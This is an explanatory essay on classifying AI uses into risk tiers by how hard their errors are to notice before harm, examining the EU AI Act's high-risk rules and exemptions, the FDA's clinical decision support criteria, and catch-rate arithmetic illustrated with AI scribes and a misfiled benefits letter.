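# Classifying AI deployments by how hard their errors are to notice before harm

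## What a risk tier measures, and what it means to notice an error in time

A risk tier is a category that a law, regulator or company assigns to a use of artificial intelligence (AI), and it determines which duties or checks apply. An email spam filter is in a low tier, with few or no duties. A system that helps a bank decide who gets a loan is in a higher tier, and the companies that build and use it may have to test it, keep records and appoint people to oversee it.

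Risk tiers exist because resources for scrutiny are limited. According to *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an organisation that tries to remove every risk may waste scarce resources, and the highest risks call for the most urgent and thorough work. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, also matches scrutiny to risk. The European Commission's *Recital 26*, one of the Act's explanatory clauses, says the rules should fit the "intensity and scope" of the risks. *Risk levels*, a guidance page from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that higher risks bring stricter regulation.

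The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines "risk" as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. NIST's definition has the same two parts. So does the one in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write product-safety standards, but a note there adds that the probability depends on how far people are exposed to a hazardous situation, whether a hazardous event occurs, and "the possibility to avoid or limit the harm".

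That last phrase makes noticing relevant, because people can usually stop the harm if they spot the error in time. A use whose errors nobody notices therefore has a higher probability of harm than one whose errors stand out. The two-part definition, read strictly, already covers detection. But an assessor who rates probability as "low" or "medium" in a single judgement can leave detection out, and nobody reading the rating could tell. The ISO/IEC note might remind the assessor to consider it, but Article 3 has no equivalent.

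### One error, from output to harm

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. One scribe's note nevertheless included a physical-examination section describing the rash.

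At that moment no one has been harmed. The rest of this story is invented, since the consultations were recorded or scripted and involved no real patients. The clinician reads the draft before signing and can notice the error most easily then, while they still remember the call. If the clinician signs anyway, the error takes effect, because the note enters the record and a later doctor treats the rash as something a colleague saw. That doctor could still notice the error by examining the patient or by comparing the note with the transcript, if anyone kept it. If the doctor instead chooses a drug based on the description, a pharmacist or the patient may object before the first dose. Once the drug has done damage, noticing the error can only limit the harm. An audit a year later would be too late for this patient but may protect others.

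"In time" therefore means before the harm, and the time available depends on the use. A month may be enough to catch an error in a draft annual report, but a minute is too long for an automated share trade. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures of AI systems by how they come to light, separately from their severity. Immediate failures set off an alert within minutes, delayed ones surface within hours or days, and silent ones emerge weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 19 were silent.

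That share is hard to generalize to ordinary deployments. An error that a reviewer catches at once seldom becomes a public incident, so the sample probably contains too many silent failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in one AI agent system, points out a bias in the other direction: such a collection contains only failures that have stopped being silent. The longest times to notice are unknown because those errors have not been noticed yet.

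### What detectability is not

Detectability is how easily someone can notice a given kind of error before it does harm. People confuse it with several related ideas.

How often a system makes errors is different from how hard those errors are to notice. Any reader can see that a transcription tool is failing if it garbles every tenth word. A tool that drops the word "not" once in a thousand sentences is far more accurate, but its errors are far harder to spot. Rare errors also make the system as a whole more work to audit. *The Verification Tax* (2026) gives a mathematical result for audits of calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If the auditor's tolerance shrinks in proportion to the error rate, errors ten times rarer require at least on the order of a hundred times as many labelled cases.

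The stakes of a deployment are separate from how hard its errors are to notice. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) analysed 774 AI cases and produced separate scales for the severity of errors, their frequency, the ease of detecting them and the effort of fixing them. In its fitness tracker example, miscounted steps are hard to notice but harm hardly anyone. A pension payment with three extra zeros, by contrast, is a serious error that is easy to notice.

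An error can also be easy to notice but impossible to undo. If an AI assistant emails a confidential file to the wrong client, the user may see the mistake within a second and have no way to get the file back. Conversely, a wrong label in a photo archive may go unnoticed for ten years and then take one click to correct.

Explainability, the degree to which a system can show the grounds for its output, helps a reviewer notice errors only if the explanation separates right answers from wrong ones. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) had AI tools cite their sources and state their confidence on office tasks typical of regulated finance. On summaries of real fund documents, stated confidence scored an average of 0.52 at telling correct statements from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance. A reviewer who relied on it would have learned almost nothing about where the errors were. Some errors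 are easy to notice without any explanation, as when someone tests a proposed solution to an equation by putting the number back in.

The most important mistake to avoid in setting tiers is confusing how detectable errors are with review depth, which is how much of the output people check, against what, and for how long. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) imagines two analysts with the same AI draft, a one-page brief that contains two wrong figures. The first compares it with the companies' filings, fixes both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The errors were equally detectable for both. A rule that requires human review does not ensure that reviewers check as thoroughly as the first analyst, and some deployments lack even that rule. CP24 (2026) reported that Ontario's auditor general found no requirement that users of AI scribes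 confirm they had checked the notes.

Bajaj distinguishes "structural" failures, which no signal available to the organisation could reveal, from "incidental" ones, which a known check would reveal if someone had installed it. A deployer can make incidental failures detectable by adding the check.

### The arithmetic of missed errors

These quantities fit into one formula:

expected harm = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × harm per error

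The catch rate is the share of errors that a deployment's actual checks find before harm. Lijo uses the same core idea. If a draft is defective with probability q and checking finds the defect with probability s, defects escape at the rate q(1 − s).

If two deployments with the same stakes each produce 10,000 outputs and 1% are wrong, each has 100 errors. If the first has a catch rate of 95% and the second 30%, 5 errors get through in the first and 70 in the second. The second deployment's expected harm is fourteen times the first's, but classifying them only by stakes and error rate would put them in the same tier.

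The catch rate is itself a product:

catch rate = share of outputs checked in time × chance that a check finds the error

The catch rate can't exceed either the share of outputs people check or the share of errors they find in those outputs. A 95% catch rate therefore requires both shares to be at least 95%. A 30% catch rate can come from perfect checks on 30% of the outputs, or from checks on every output that miss 70% of the errors. The remedy is more checking in the first case, and better checking or output that is easier to check in the second.

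The split assumes that errors are as common among the checked outputs as among the rest. A reviewer who knows where to look can do better, and the first factor should then be the share of the *wrong* outputs that get a timely check. Ahuja found that when a tool stated no confidence, reviewers had to read 100% of its output because they had no basis for skipping any of it. When the tool cited sources and stated its confidence, reading 49% was enough to keep the remaining errors within 1% in 17 of 20 configurations. The 49% is an average over several kinds of task, and the summaries show that it can be far off for a particular one.

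Someone must also correct an error after finding it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment errors in the US food-assistance programme, varies flagging and correction separately. In the base case, the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and people correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. Lowering either rate to 60% reduces that share to 48%. When review relied on AI flags alone, 17 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target with either weaker flagging or weaker correction. When ordinary review also covered unflagged cases, 25 reached it with weaker flagging and 24 with weaker correction.

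A catch rate means little without the number of false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives the example of an invented organisation that detects 50.0% of errors unaided and 91.1% with a checking tool, and flags 5% of correct outputs in both cases. Applied to the 10,000 outputs above, these rates would mean 50 missed errors without the tool and about 9 with it. Either way, staff would also have to look into 495 false alarms.

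The formula treats the error rate and the catch rate as independent, but in real work they are likely to move together. In Lijo's model, a worker stops when another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute. Suppose a defect takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, and wastes 600 if it escapes. The worker then stops when the chance of a remaining defect falls to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If the AI errs in 10% of drafts, the worker catches roughly 92% of the defects. If it errs in 2%, the worker checks less and catches about 58%. About 85 defects per 10,000 drafts escape in both cases, so the more accurate AI saves time but doesn't reduce the number of escaped defects.

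The exact equality depends on the model's assumptions about how searching works, and people may be less calculating, but the direction is still plausible. Mistaken trust makes matters worse. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, which is only indirect evidence about people. When the reviewer was told that the drafting system erred a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

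### Where an error shows

How likely a checker is to catch an error depends heavily on what they have to look at. A careful reader can spot some errors from a single output alone, such as a letter that gives two different dates for one appointment, or a column of figures that does not add up.

Other errors are visible only when the output is compared with its source material. The invented examination of the rash and a wrong allergy both read perfectly well in the note, and a clinic that deletes its transcripts can't check the note against them. Fox and colleagues found such failures by giving two AI models the full note and transcript and telling them to refute every suspected error they reasonably could. After this step, 31.3% of the 565 notes still contained at least one verified failure. Omissions are the clearest case because they leave nothing in the note to look at, and they made up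 23.1% of the verified findings. Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, evidently had this problem in mind at her own appointment, when she asked her doctor, who was using a scribe, to look at the transcript afterwards (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026).

Even with the source at hand, the number of errors a reviewer counts depends on what the reviewer accepts as an error, so a catch rate is almost meaningless without a stated standard. Fox and colleagues kept the model and the evidence fixed and changed only the instruction, from strict to lenient about accepting suspected errors. The share of suspected errors accepted as real rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

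A third kind of error is visible only across many cases. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people in London, made a copy of each with the gender swapped, and had AI models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma, a 2024 model, described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3, also from 2024, showed no difference. A social worker who read one of Gemma's summaries, even beside the full file, might think it a little thin, but could not see that a man with the same file would have come across as needier. For this kind of bias, case-by-case review has a catch rate near zero however many cases people read, so an organisation needs a different kind of check.

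### Three views of classification

People who design risk tiers have sorted AI uses in three ways. Some sort by field and stakes, as the EU AI Act largely does. Others sort by how much a decision relies on the AI's output and how much human review it gets. A third group scores detectability separately, alongside severity and frequency, as engineers have long done for machines.

They sometimes overlap. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) sets tiers by the AI's influence on a decision and the consequence of a wrong one, and it treats the detectability of an error before harm as one element of consequence. But its matrix gives consequence a single rating of low, medium or high. Two uses can get the same rating, one because its errors are grave and the other because they are hard to notice, and the tier doesn't show this difference.

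## Classifying by use and stakes: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most developed attempt to sort AI by field of use and stakes. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, the next level, are legal but carry heavy duties. The third level is limited risk, and the Act sets no rules for the fourth.

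On the same page, the Commission says Europe needs such a law partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. That can make it hard to tell whether someone has lost out unfairly, for example in an application for a public benefit. But this difficulty hardly affects which systems count as high-risk.

### The two routes into the high-risk tier

The company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name is the "provider", and an organisation that uses the system is a "deployer". The provider must work out the system's tier before putting it on the market. Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk tier. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the wording after the July 2026 amendments.

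Article 6(1) covers AI systems that meet two conditions. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The product must also need an assessment by an outside body before it can be sold. In 2026 the legislators narrowed the first condition. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or the non-safety side of quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI sensor that checks a lift's cable for wear would presumably still count, while one that checks the cabin for scratches would not. The exclusion depends on the harm a failure could do, regardless of how easy the failure is to notice.

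Article 6(2) covers the uses Annex III lists under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count, such as evaluating whether a person is eligible for public assistance benefits, which is listed under essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May to help providers and authorities apply Article 6, give examples for each area.

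A system on the list can still escape the tier under Article 6(3). The reasoning is that some systems work in a sensitive area without materially influencing anyone's decision. The provider has to show that at least one of four conditions holds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade that each applicant wants to enter.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
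- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and the provider does not mean it to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". One example is a tool that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files or giving an official the relevant legal provisions.

These exemptions apply only to systems on the Annex III list, and never to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for deviations from a company's past hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. Looking for deviations might be exempt on its own, but the tool is high-risk because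 it also profiles the recruiters.

A provider also cannot split a system into parts and claim an exemption for each one. The Commission treats AI components that jointly influence decisions about individuals as a single system, including AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

A provider that claims an exemption decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can request the documentation, re-examine the classification, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

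### Where the rules stand

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates because, according to its recitals, technical standards and the national bodies that are to assess compliance were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. By that month, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

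The Commission's guidelines are also late. Article 6(5) set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared in May. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported that the consultation closed on 23 July. A week later, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still listed these guidelines as a draft, although the Commission had by then adopted its final guidelines on transparency. The Commission's own page still presents a draft. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports a promise to adopt the final text by the end of 2026.

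Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the draft is the best evidence of how the Commission reads Article 6, and it is unusually direct about human review.

### What human review can change

Paragraph 70 of the draft makes intended purpose the "only relevant determinant" of whether Article 6(2) applies. Having a person check every output does not change the system's purpose, so the European Commission concludes that it does not affect the classification. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether the recruiter rereads every CV or accepts the rankings without checking them.

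Human involvement does count indirectly. Under paragraph 71, it can help a provider show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system only improves finished human work. For example, if a tool gives an official a list of statutes and the official then does the whole assessment, the official's role helps make the tool's task preparatory. That role is evidence of where the tool sits in the decision, but not of how often the official would catch a wrong statute. The Commission adds that a provider cannot exempt a system just by requiring human involvement. It is warier here than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which gives weight to whether a doctor can check the basis of a software recommendation.

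Paragraph 88 goes further by ruling out any separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk, or any risk at all, once it meets one of the four conditions, even though some risk may remain. Article 6(3) opens by referring to systems that pose no "significant risk of harm", but on the Commission's reading a provider or an authority cannot argue about that risk directly.

The provider of an exam-scoring tool cannot escape the high-risk tier by arguing that students would spot a wrong mark immediately, and an authority cannot pull an exempt tool back into the tier because its errors are almost impossible to see. The Commission softens the rule a little by asking for a narrow reading of the exemption conditions, based on the principle that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome.

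The quality of the review matters only in the exemption for tools that detect departures from past decisions. Under paragraph 102, "proper" human review in this exemption should be meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer should consider the tool's result together with the elements that went into the original assessment. The tool has to flag a discrepancy and give information about it.

That is a standard of review depth, because it specifies what the reviewer must check the output against. But it is incomplete, since the Commission does not suggest how long a proper review takes or what share of errors it should catch. The exemption also depends on what the provider intends, so a provider could apparently satisfy it on paper without ever observing a reviewer at work.

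### The criteria for adding uses

The Commission can add a use to Annex III if it falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria for judging that risk. These criteria would have been the natural place for legislators to make detectability affect the tier.

| Criteria in Article 7(2) | What the Commission must consider | Bearing on noticing errors |
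|---|---|---|
| (a), (b), (c) | Intended purpose, extent of use, kind and amount of data | None |
| (d) | How autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override it | Indirect: people override only what they have noticed |
| (e) | Harm already caused, or significant concerns about it, as reports and allegations show | Depends on someone having noticed |
| (f), (g) | Extent of the harm, and whether people can opt out of the outcome | None |
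| (h) | Imbalance of power, including differences in knowledge | Indirect: people who know less may find errors harder to see |
| (i) | How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | Reversibility, which helps only after someone has noticed |
| (j) | Benefits of the system | None |
| (k) | Redress and preventive measures in existing EU law | Partial: redress needs a noticed error, while prevention might include checks |

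None of the criteria covers how hard an error is to notice. The one on override comes closest, but an official with full power to reverse a decision will still let a wrong refusal through if it looks right. Under the reversibility criterion, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, but this criterion too concerns what happens after somebody has found the error.

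Criterion (e) may even understate the risk of uses whose errors are hard to notice. Its evidence consists largely of reports and documented allegations. A use whose errors go unnoticed will have fewer of these than one whose errors come to light quickly, so it will appear to have a good safety record.

The Commission could still consider detection when it estimates the probability of harm, but Article 7(2) doesn't require it to.

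The criteria in a Brazilian bill, PL 2338/2023, relate more closely than the EU AI Act's to how hard errors are to notice. As introduced in the Senate in 2023, the bill would have a public authority update the list of high-risk uses using several criteria. Some resemble the European ones, such as large scale and harm that is difficult to reverse. Another is a low degree of transparency, explainability and auditability that makes the system hard to control or supervise.

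The Brazilian criterion comes closer to detectability because a regulator applying it would have to ask whether an outsider could find out that the system had gone wrong. The Commission can apply all eleven of its own criteria without asking that. The Brazilian criterion still doesn't quite measure detectability, since an opaque system can make obvious errors, and errors in a system with perfect records can go unnoticed if nobody reads the records.

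### Noticing errors after classification

For systems already in the high-risk tier, Article 14 of the Act addresses how people notice errors. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They are also expected to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

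Article 14's oversight requirements make it possible for overseers to notice errors, but don't measure whether they do. The article sets no minimum catch rate, and an overseer who is well aware of automation bias may still miss most of the errors. It comes closest to prescribing review depth for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. As a rule, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

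Other provisions help people notice errors later. High-risk systems must automatically log events. Deployers must monitor the system in use and keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must also run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to see when it needs correcting. Article 9 requires them to evaluate any new risks this reveals.

Six months is too short a time to keep logs of some decisions. If an audit in December finds a wrong decision from January, the log needed to explain it may be gone. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers only malfunctions that lead to harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. It therefore excludes errors that a reviewer catches in time, although a record of them would be good evidence of how well the reviewers were doing.

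Under Article 9, providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. A provider could choose the reviewers' catch rate as one of those metrics, but the article does not require it.

### Why keep reviewers out of the classification?

There are good reasons to base the tier on intended purpose. A provider has to settle the tier before the system has any users, when nobody can measure how often people catch its errors before harm occurs. But the provider knows what it is selling the system for, because it writes the instructions and the sales material. The provider, its customers and the regulator can all read these documents and have a fair chance of agreeing on the tier.

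The Act also governs products that cross borders, and the Commission stresses in its draft that a classification has the same effect in every member state. If the tier depended on review depth instead, Lijo's two analysts, one careful and one quick, would have put the same tool in two different tiers on the same morning. A vendor with 300 customers might need 300 classifications, and any of them could lapse when an office lost staff.

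The most persuasive argument against letting a human check lower a system's tier is that every vendor would add one to evade the high-risk rules. A "confirm" button is easy to build, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer reads closely or just clicks through. Such a rule could also end the oversight it rewards, because human oversight is one of the duties of the high-risk tier, and a system that left the tier would no longer have to keep it.

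According to the European Commission, the provider of a product with many uses cannot avoid the high-risk tier by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples and marketing promote them.

Borak reports that business groups complain that the draft leaves legal uncertainty and may include too many systems in the tier, including general-purpose AI. Phrases such as "materially influence" and "preparatory task" are indeed open to much dispute.

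A more basic limit of the case is that its arguments are about review depth and have much less force against detectability. Review depth varies from office to office and a vendor can fake it, whereas detectability depends largely on the kind of error and on what the reader has in front of them. A provider can often work that out before the first sale. For instance, it knows whether its tool leaves any trace when it drops a document. Taking detectability into account need not let providers avoid stricter tiers, as long as hard-to-notice errors could only raise a tier and a promised reviewer could never lower one.

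### A misfiled letter in a benefits office

An office that decides disability benefit claims might buy an AI tool that scans incoming post, converts it to text and files each item in one of four fixed folders: identity, income, medical evidence and general correspondence. An applicant might then send a letter from her specialist that opens with a change of appointment and goes on to explain that she can no longer stand for more than ten minutes. If the tool files the letter under general correspondence, the caseworker could find only a short note from a family doctor in the medical folder and refuse the claim.

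Nothing on the caseworker's screen is wrong. The doctor's note is genuine, and the refusal follows sensibly from it. The error is an omission, like many of the errors Fox and colleagues found in AI-written clinical notes, but it occurs a step earlier, in the evidence. To notice it, the caseworker would have to open a folder she has no particular reason to open, or go back to the original post. The applicant might notice if the refusal lists the evidence the office considered, but by then she has already lost the benefit, at least for a while.

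Annex III may not cover the tool, because the listed use is evaluating eligibility and the tool does not evaluate anything. In that case the provider does not even have to register it. If the tool is covered, because filing counts as part of the work on eligibility, an exemption probably applies. Recital 53 of the Act gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow procedural task, and indexing as an example of preparatory work.

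The Commission's draft also describes a tool very similar to this one, which scans visa files, converts them to text, sorts the items into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. The Commission thinks it could be exempt, as long as it does not hide documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them, label them as more or less useful, or suggest next steps.

The exemption depends on what the provider intends the tool to do. A tool built to hide one letter in a hundred would lose the exemption under the condition about hiding documents, but a tool that did so by mistake would seem to keep it. The condition therefore seems not to help the applicant, because although her letter was hidden in effect, nobody intended the misfiling.

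The applicant's lawyer would have two better arguments. First, Recital 53 describes preparatory work as having a very low possible impact on the assessment that follows, and losing the main piece of evidence does not fit that description. Second, the draft denies the exemption to a function linked to a high-risk system if that function structures or feeds outputs that materially influence an individual case, and it gives an application for public benefits as an example.

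Neither argument is secure. An opponent of the first would cite paragraph 88, which allows no separate assessment of risk, and point out that the same recital gives indexing as an example of harmless preparation. The second works only if the office also uses a high-risk AI system. If an AI system scores each claim from the contents of the folders, the Commission would probably treat the two tools as one, and the filing would be high-risk. If a caseworker reads the folders instead, the filing is probably exempt, even though the letter is just as lost.

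The exemption also deprives the applicant of most of the Act's safeguards for noticing errors. The provider does not have to design the tool for oversight under Article 14 or build in automatic logs, and the Act does not require the office to monitor the tool. The provider's written assessment must cover the tool's intended purpose, why the use is on the list, which exemption applies, and why the tool does not profile anyone. It does not have to cover how often the tool misfiles a letter or who would find out. In 2026, the legislators also shortened the registration entry for exempt systems to cut costs.

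The formula for expected harm shows how the tiers can end up in the wrong order. Suppose a second office files its post by hand but uses an AI system to score eligibility, which puts that system in the high-risk tier. Each office handles 2,000 claims. If the scoring system wrongly recommends refusal in 2% of claims and staff catch 80% of those errors, eight people wrongly lose their benefit. If the first office's filing tool misplaces a decisive document in 1% of claims and staff catch only 20% of those errors, 16 people wrongly lose theirs. These figures are invented, and a real filing tool may do much better. But the harm per error is the same in both offices, so in this example the exempt tool does twice as much harm despite having half the error rate.

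Putting every sorting tool in the high-risk tier would still be a mistake. Clerks misfile letters too, and the full set of duties would be expensive for software that usually works and does little damage when it fails. A much smaller duty would deal with this error: requiring the tool to show, at the top of each file, a list of every document received, with its sender and the folder it went to. A caseworker who saw a hospital's name next to "general correspondence" would have a reason to open that folder before refusing the claim.

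## Classifying by reliance and human review: medicine, banking and public decisions

A hospital pharmacist and a newly qualified doctor might use the same program to check whether two drugs interact. The pharmacist knows most of the answers and uses the program as a reminder, while the doctor prescribes whatever it recommends. A wrong answer will probably do no harm in the pharmacy but could easily reach a patient on the ward, even though the software, field and stakes are the same.

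Some regulators classify AI by reliance, which is how much a decision rests on the AI's output compared with other evidence. They reason that an output harms nobody until someone acts on it, and that a person with other evidence may notice an error before acting. Other evidence raises the catch rate in the formula for expected harm, but only if it would look different when the AI is wrong and someone compares it with the AI's output. For example, a second tool that reads the same mislabelled blood sample will repeat the mistake.

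### The FDA's test for clinical software

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease generally counts as a medical device, and the FDA may have to clear or approve it before anyone can sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made an exception for some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or advice about a patient's care. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exception, but only the statute is binding.

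Software has to meet four criteria to stay outside device regulation:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
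4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The first three criteria concern the data, the user and the kind of output, and only criterion 4 concerns checking. Software that reads a scan is therefore a device even if a radiologist could easily check it, and so is software that advises patients.

To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the developer state what the software is for and which inputs it needs, explain in plain language how the algorithm works, and report how well it did in validation studies. For each patient, the output should also show the relevant facts and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

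One of the FDA's examples is a tool that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It passes because it identifies the practice guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and shows whether any expected information was missing from the record. A specialist who sees a surprising option can trace it to the criterion the patient supposedly meets and check it against the record.

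A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the FDA's criterion, although its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The clinician cannot see which parts of the record it considered, which variables drove the recommendation, or whether the developer tested it on data independent of the training data. A tool that ranks depression treatments also fails, because it does not provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or identify which studies best match the patient. The FDA distinguishes these tools from the kidney tool by what the clinician can see, not by their error rates.

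This brings detectability into the tier more directly than anything in the EU AI Act's classification rules. The disability claimant lost her benefit because a decisive letter went into the wrong folder. The flag for missing information addresses that kind of error, but it would not have helped her. Software can report a missing potassium result because it is set up to check for one, but nobody would have set it up to check for a letter from that particular specialist.

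The criterion also places some high-stakes decisions in the lower tier. For example, a tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs can stay outside device regulation if an oncologist can examine the studies behind the ranking. The severity of possible harm matters only in two limits on this exception. The exception does not cover software that meets the statutory criteria for the highest-risk class of devices, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services can withdraw it from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

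### Why urgent decisions fail the test

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet criterion 4 because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. It connects this with automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the software did not prompt them. The FDA says this bias increases in urgent situations because clinicians have no time to consider other information.

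An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it shows every step of how it reached its result. A tool's tier can also depend on its time frame. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it intends to oversee a version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours. It makes a similar distinction between tools that choose a care pathway for chronic low back pain and tools that choose one for back pain after an accident.

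Before 2026, the FDA considered urgency under criterion 3. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the move to criterion 4 as a technical response to earlier complaints and says the FDA's overall approach is unchanged. The law firm also points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision is time-critical. According to the National Law Review, the term could cover many health care settings.

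Moving urgency from criterion 3, where it was a feature of the recommendation, to criterion 4 may change little for developers. But it makes the logic of the tier clearer, because urgency is now treated as a reason to think that nobody will check the recommendation.

The urgency of a decision helps predict whether an error will get past the clinician, but it is a poor guide to how long the error will stay hidden afterwards. A prediction of a heart attack within 24 hours can be checked by the next day, so a hospital that tracked the results could discover a faulty program within weeks. If a program underestimates risk over ten years, patients may go without treatment for most of a decade before anyone can compare its estimates with what happened. The FDA concentrates on the 24-hour program, which is reasonable because feedback the next day comes too late for the patient being treated, but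 the ten-year program could be more dangerous for all the patients who come later.

A clinician can also be short of time when the decision is not urgent. In its examples of software that passes, the FDA expects the clinician to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies. If a ranking of chemotherapy drugs rests on twelve studies and an oncologist spends ten minutes on each, the review takes two hours. Few oncologists could do that for every patient. The FDA recommends putting the most decision-relevant information first and avoiding information overload. That would help, but even a good summary of the twelve studies could contain errors.

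### Evidence that clinicians actually review

Criterion 4 concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so the software does not become a device just because a clinician accepts every recommendation without opening the explanation.

The FDA comes closest to asking for evidence in one sentence, where it says developers may need to perform usability testing "in some cases". It does not specify the cases or set a minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch. A developer could presumably satisfy the FDA by showing that clinicians can find and understand the explanation for a recommendation, without testing whether they reject a wrong one.

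A more demanding test would use seeded errors, which a tester puts into the work on purpose. Twenty clinicians could each receive 30 recommendations, three of them wrong, along with the product's usual explanations. If they rejected only 20 of the 60 wrong recommendations, it would be hard to argue that the software enables them to rely on their own judgement. The test would be artificial, since people tend to take more care when they know they are in a study, but that would make a poor result more worrying.

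The main argument for keeping reviewers out of the EU tiers is that a provider must settle the tier before the first sale. That argument applies here too, because designers control what they put on the screen but not how many patients a clinic books in a morning. The design also matters, since a careful clinician can catch a wrong recommendation from the kidney tool but can tell little about the mammography tool, however careful they are.

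The weak step is inferring that clinicians who can review the advice will not rely primarily on it. Some may rely on a tool more once they see citations and a tidy explanation, whether or not they read them. Explanations can also fail to distinguish good output from bad, as Ahuja found. Criterion 4 tests part of detectability but assumes, without testing, that clinicians review the advice in enough depth. Once software passes, the device rules do not require its developer to check that assumption.

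### Model influence and decision consequence

The FDA takes a different approach when a drug company uses AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for showing that a model is credible enough for a particular role. The company first defines the question it wants to answer and the model's part in answering it. It then rates the "model risk", plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

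Model risk combines two ratings, which the company makes independently. "Model influence" is the FDA's name for reliance, and "decision consequence" is how significant the adverse outcome of a wrong decision would be. Model risk rises with either rating. The FDA may request only minimal information about a low-risk model, but may want full details of a high-risk model, its data and its testing, as well as stricter performance criteria.

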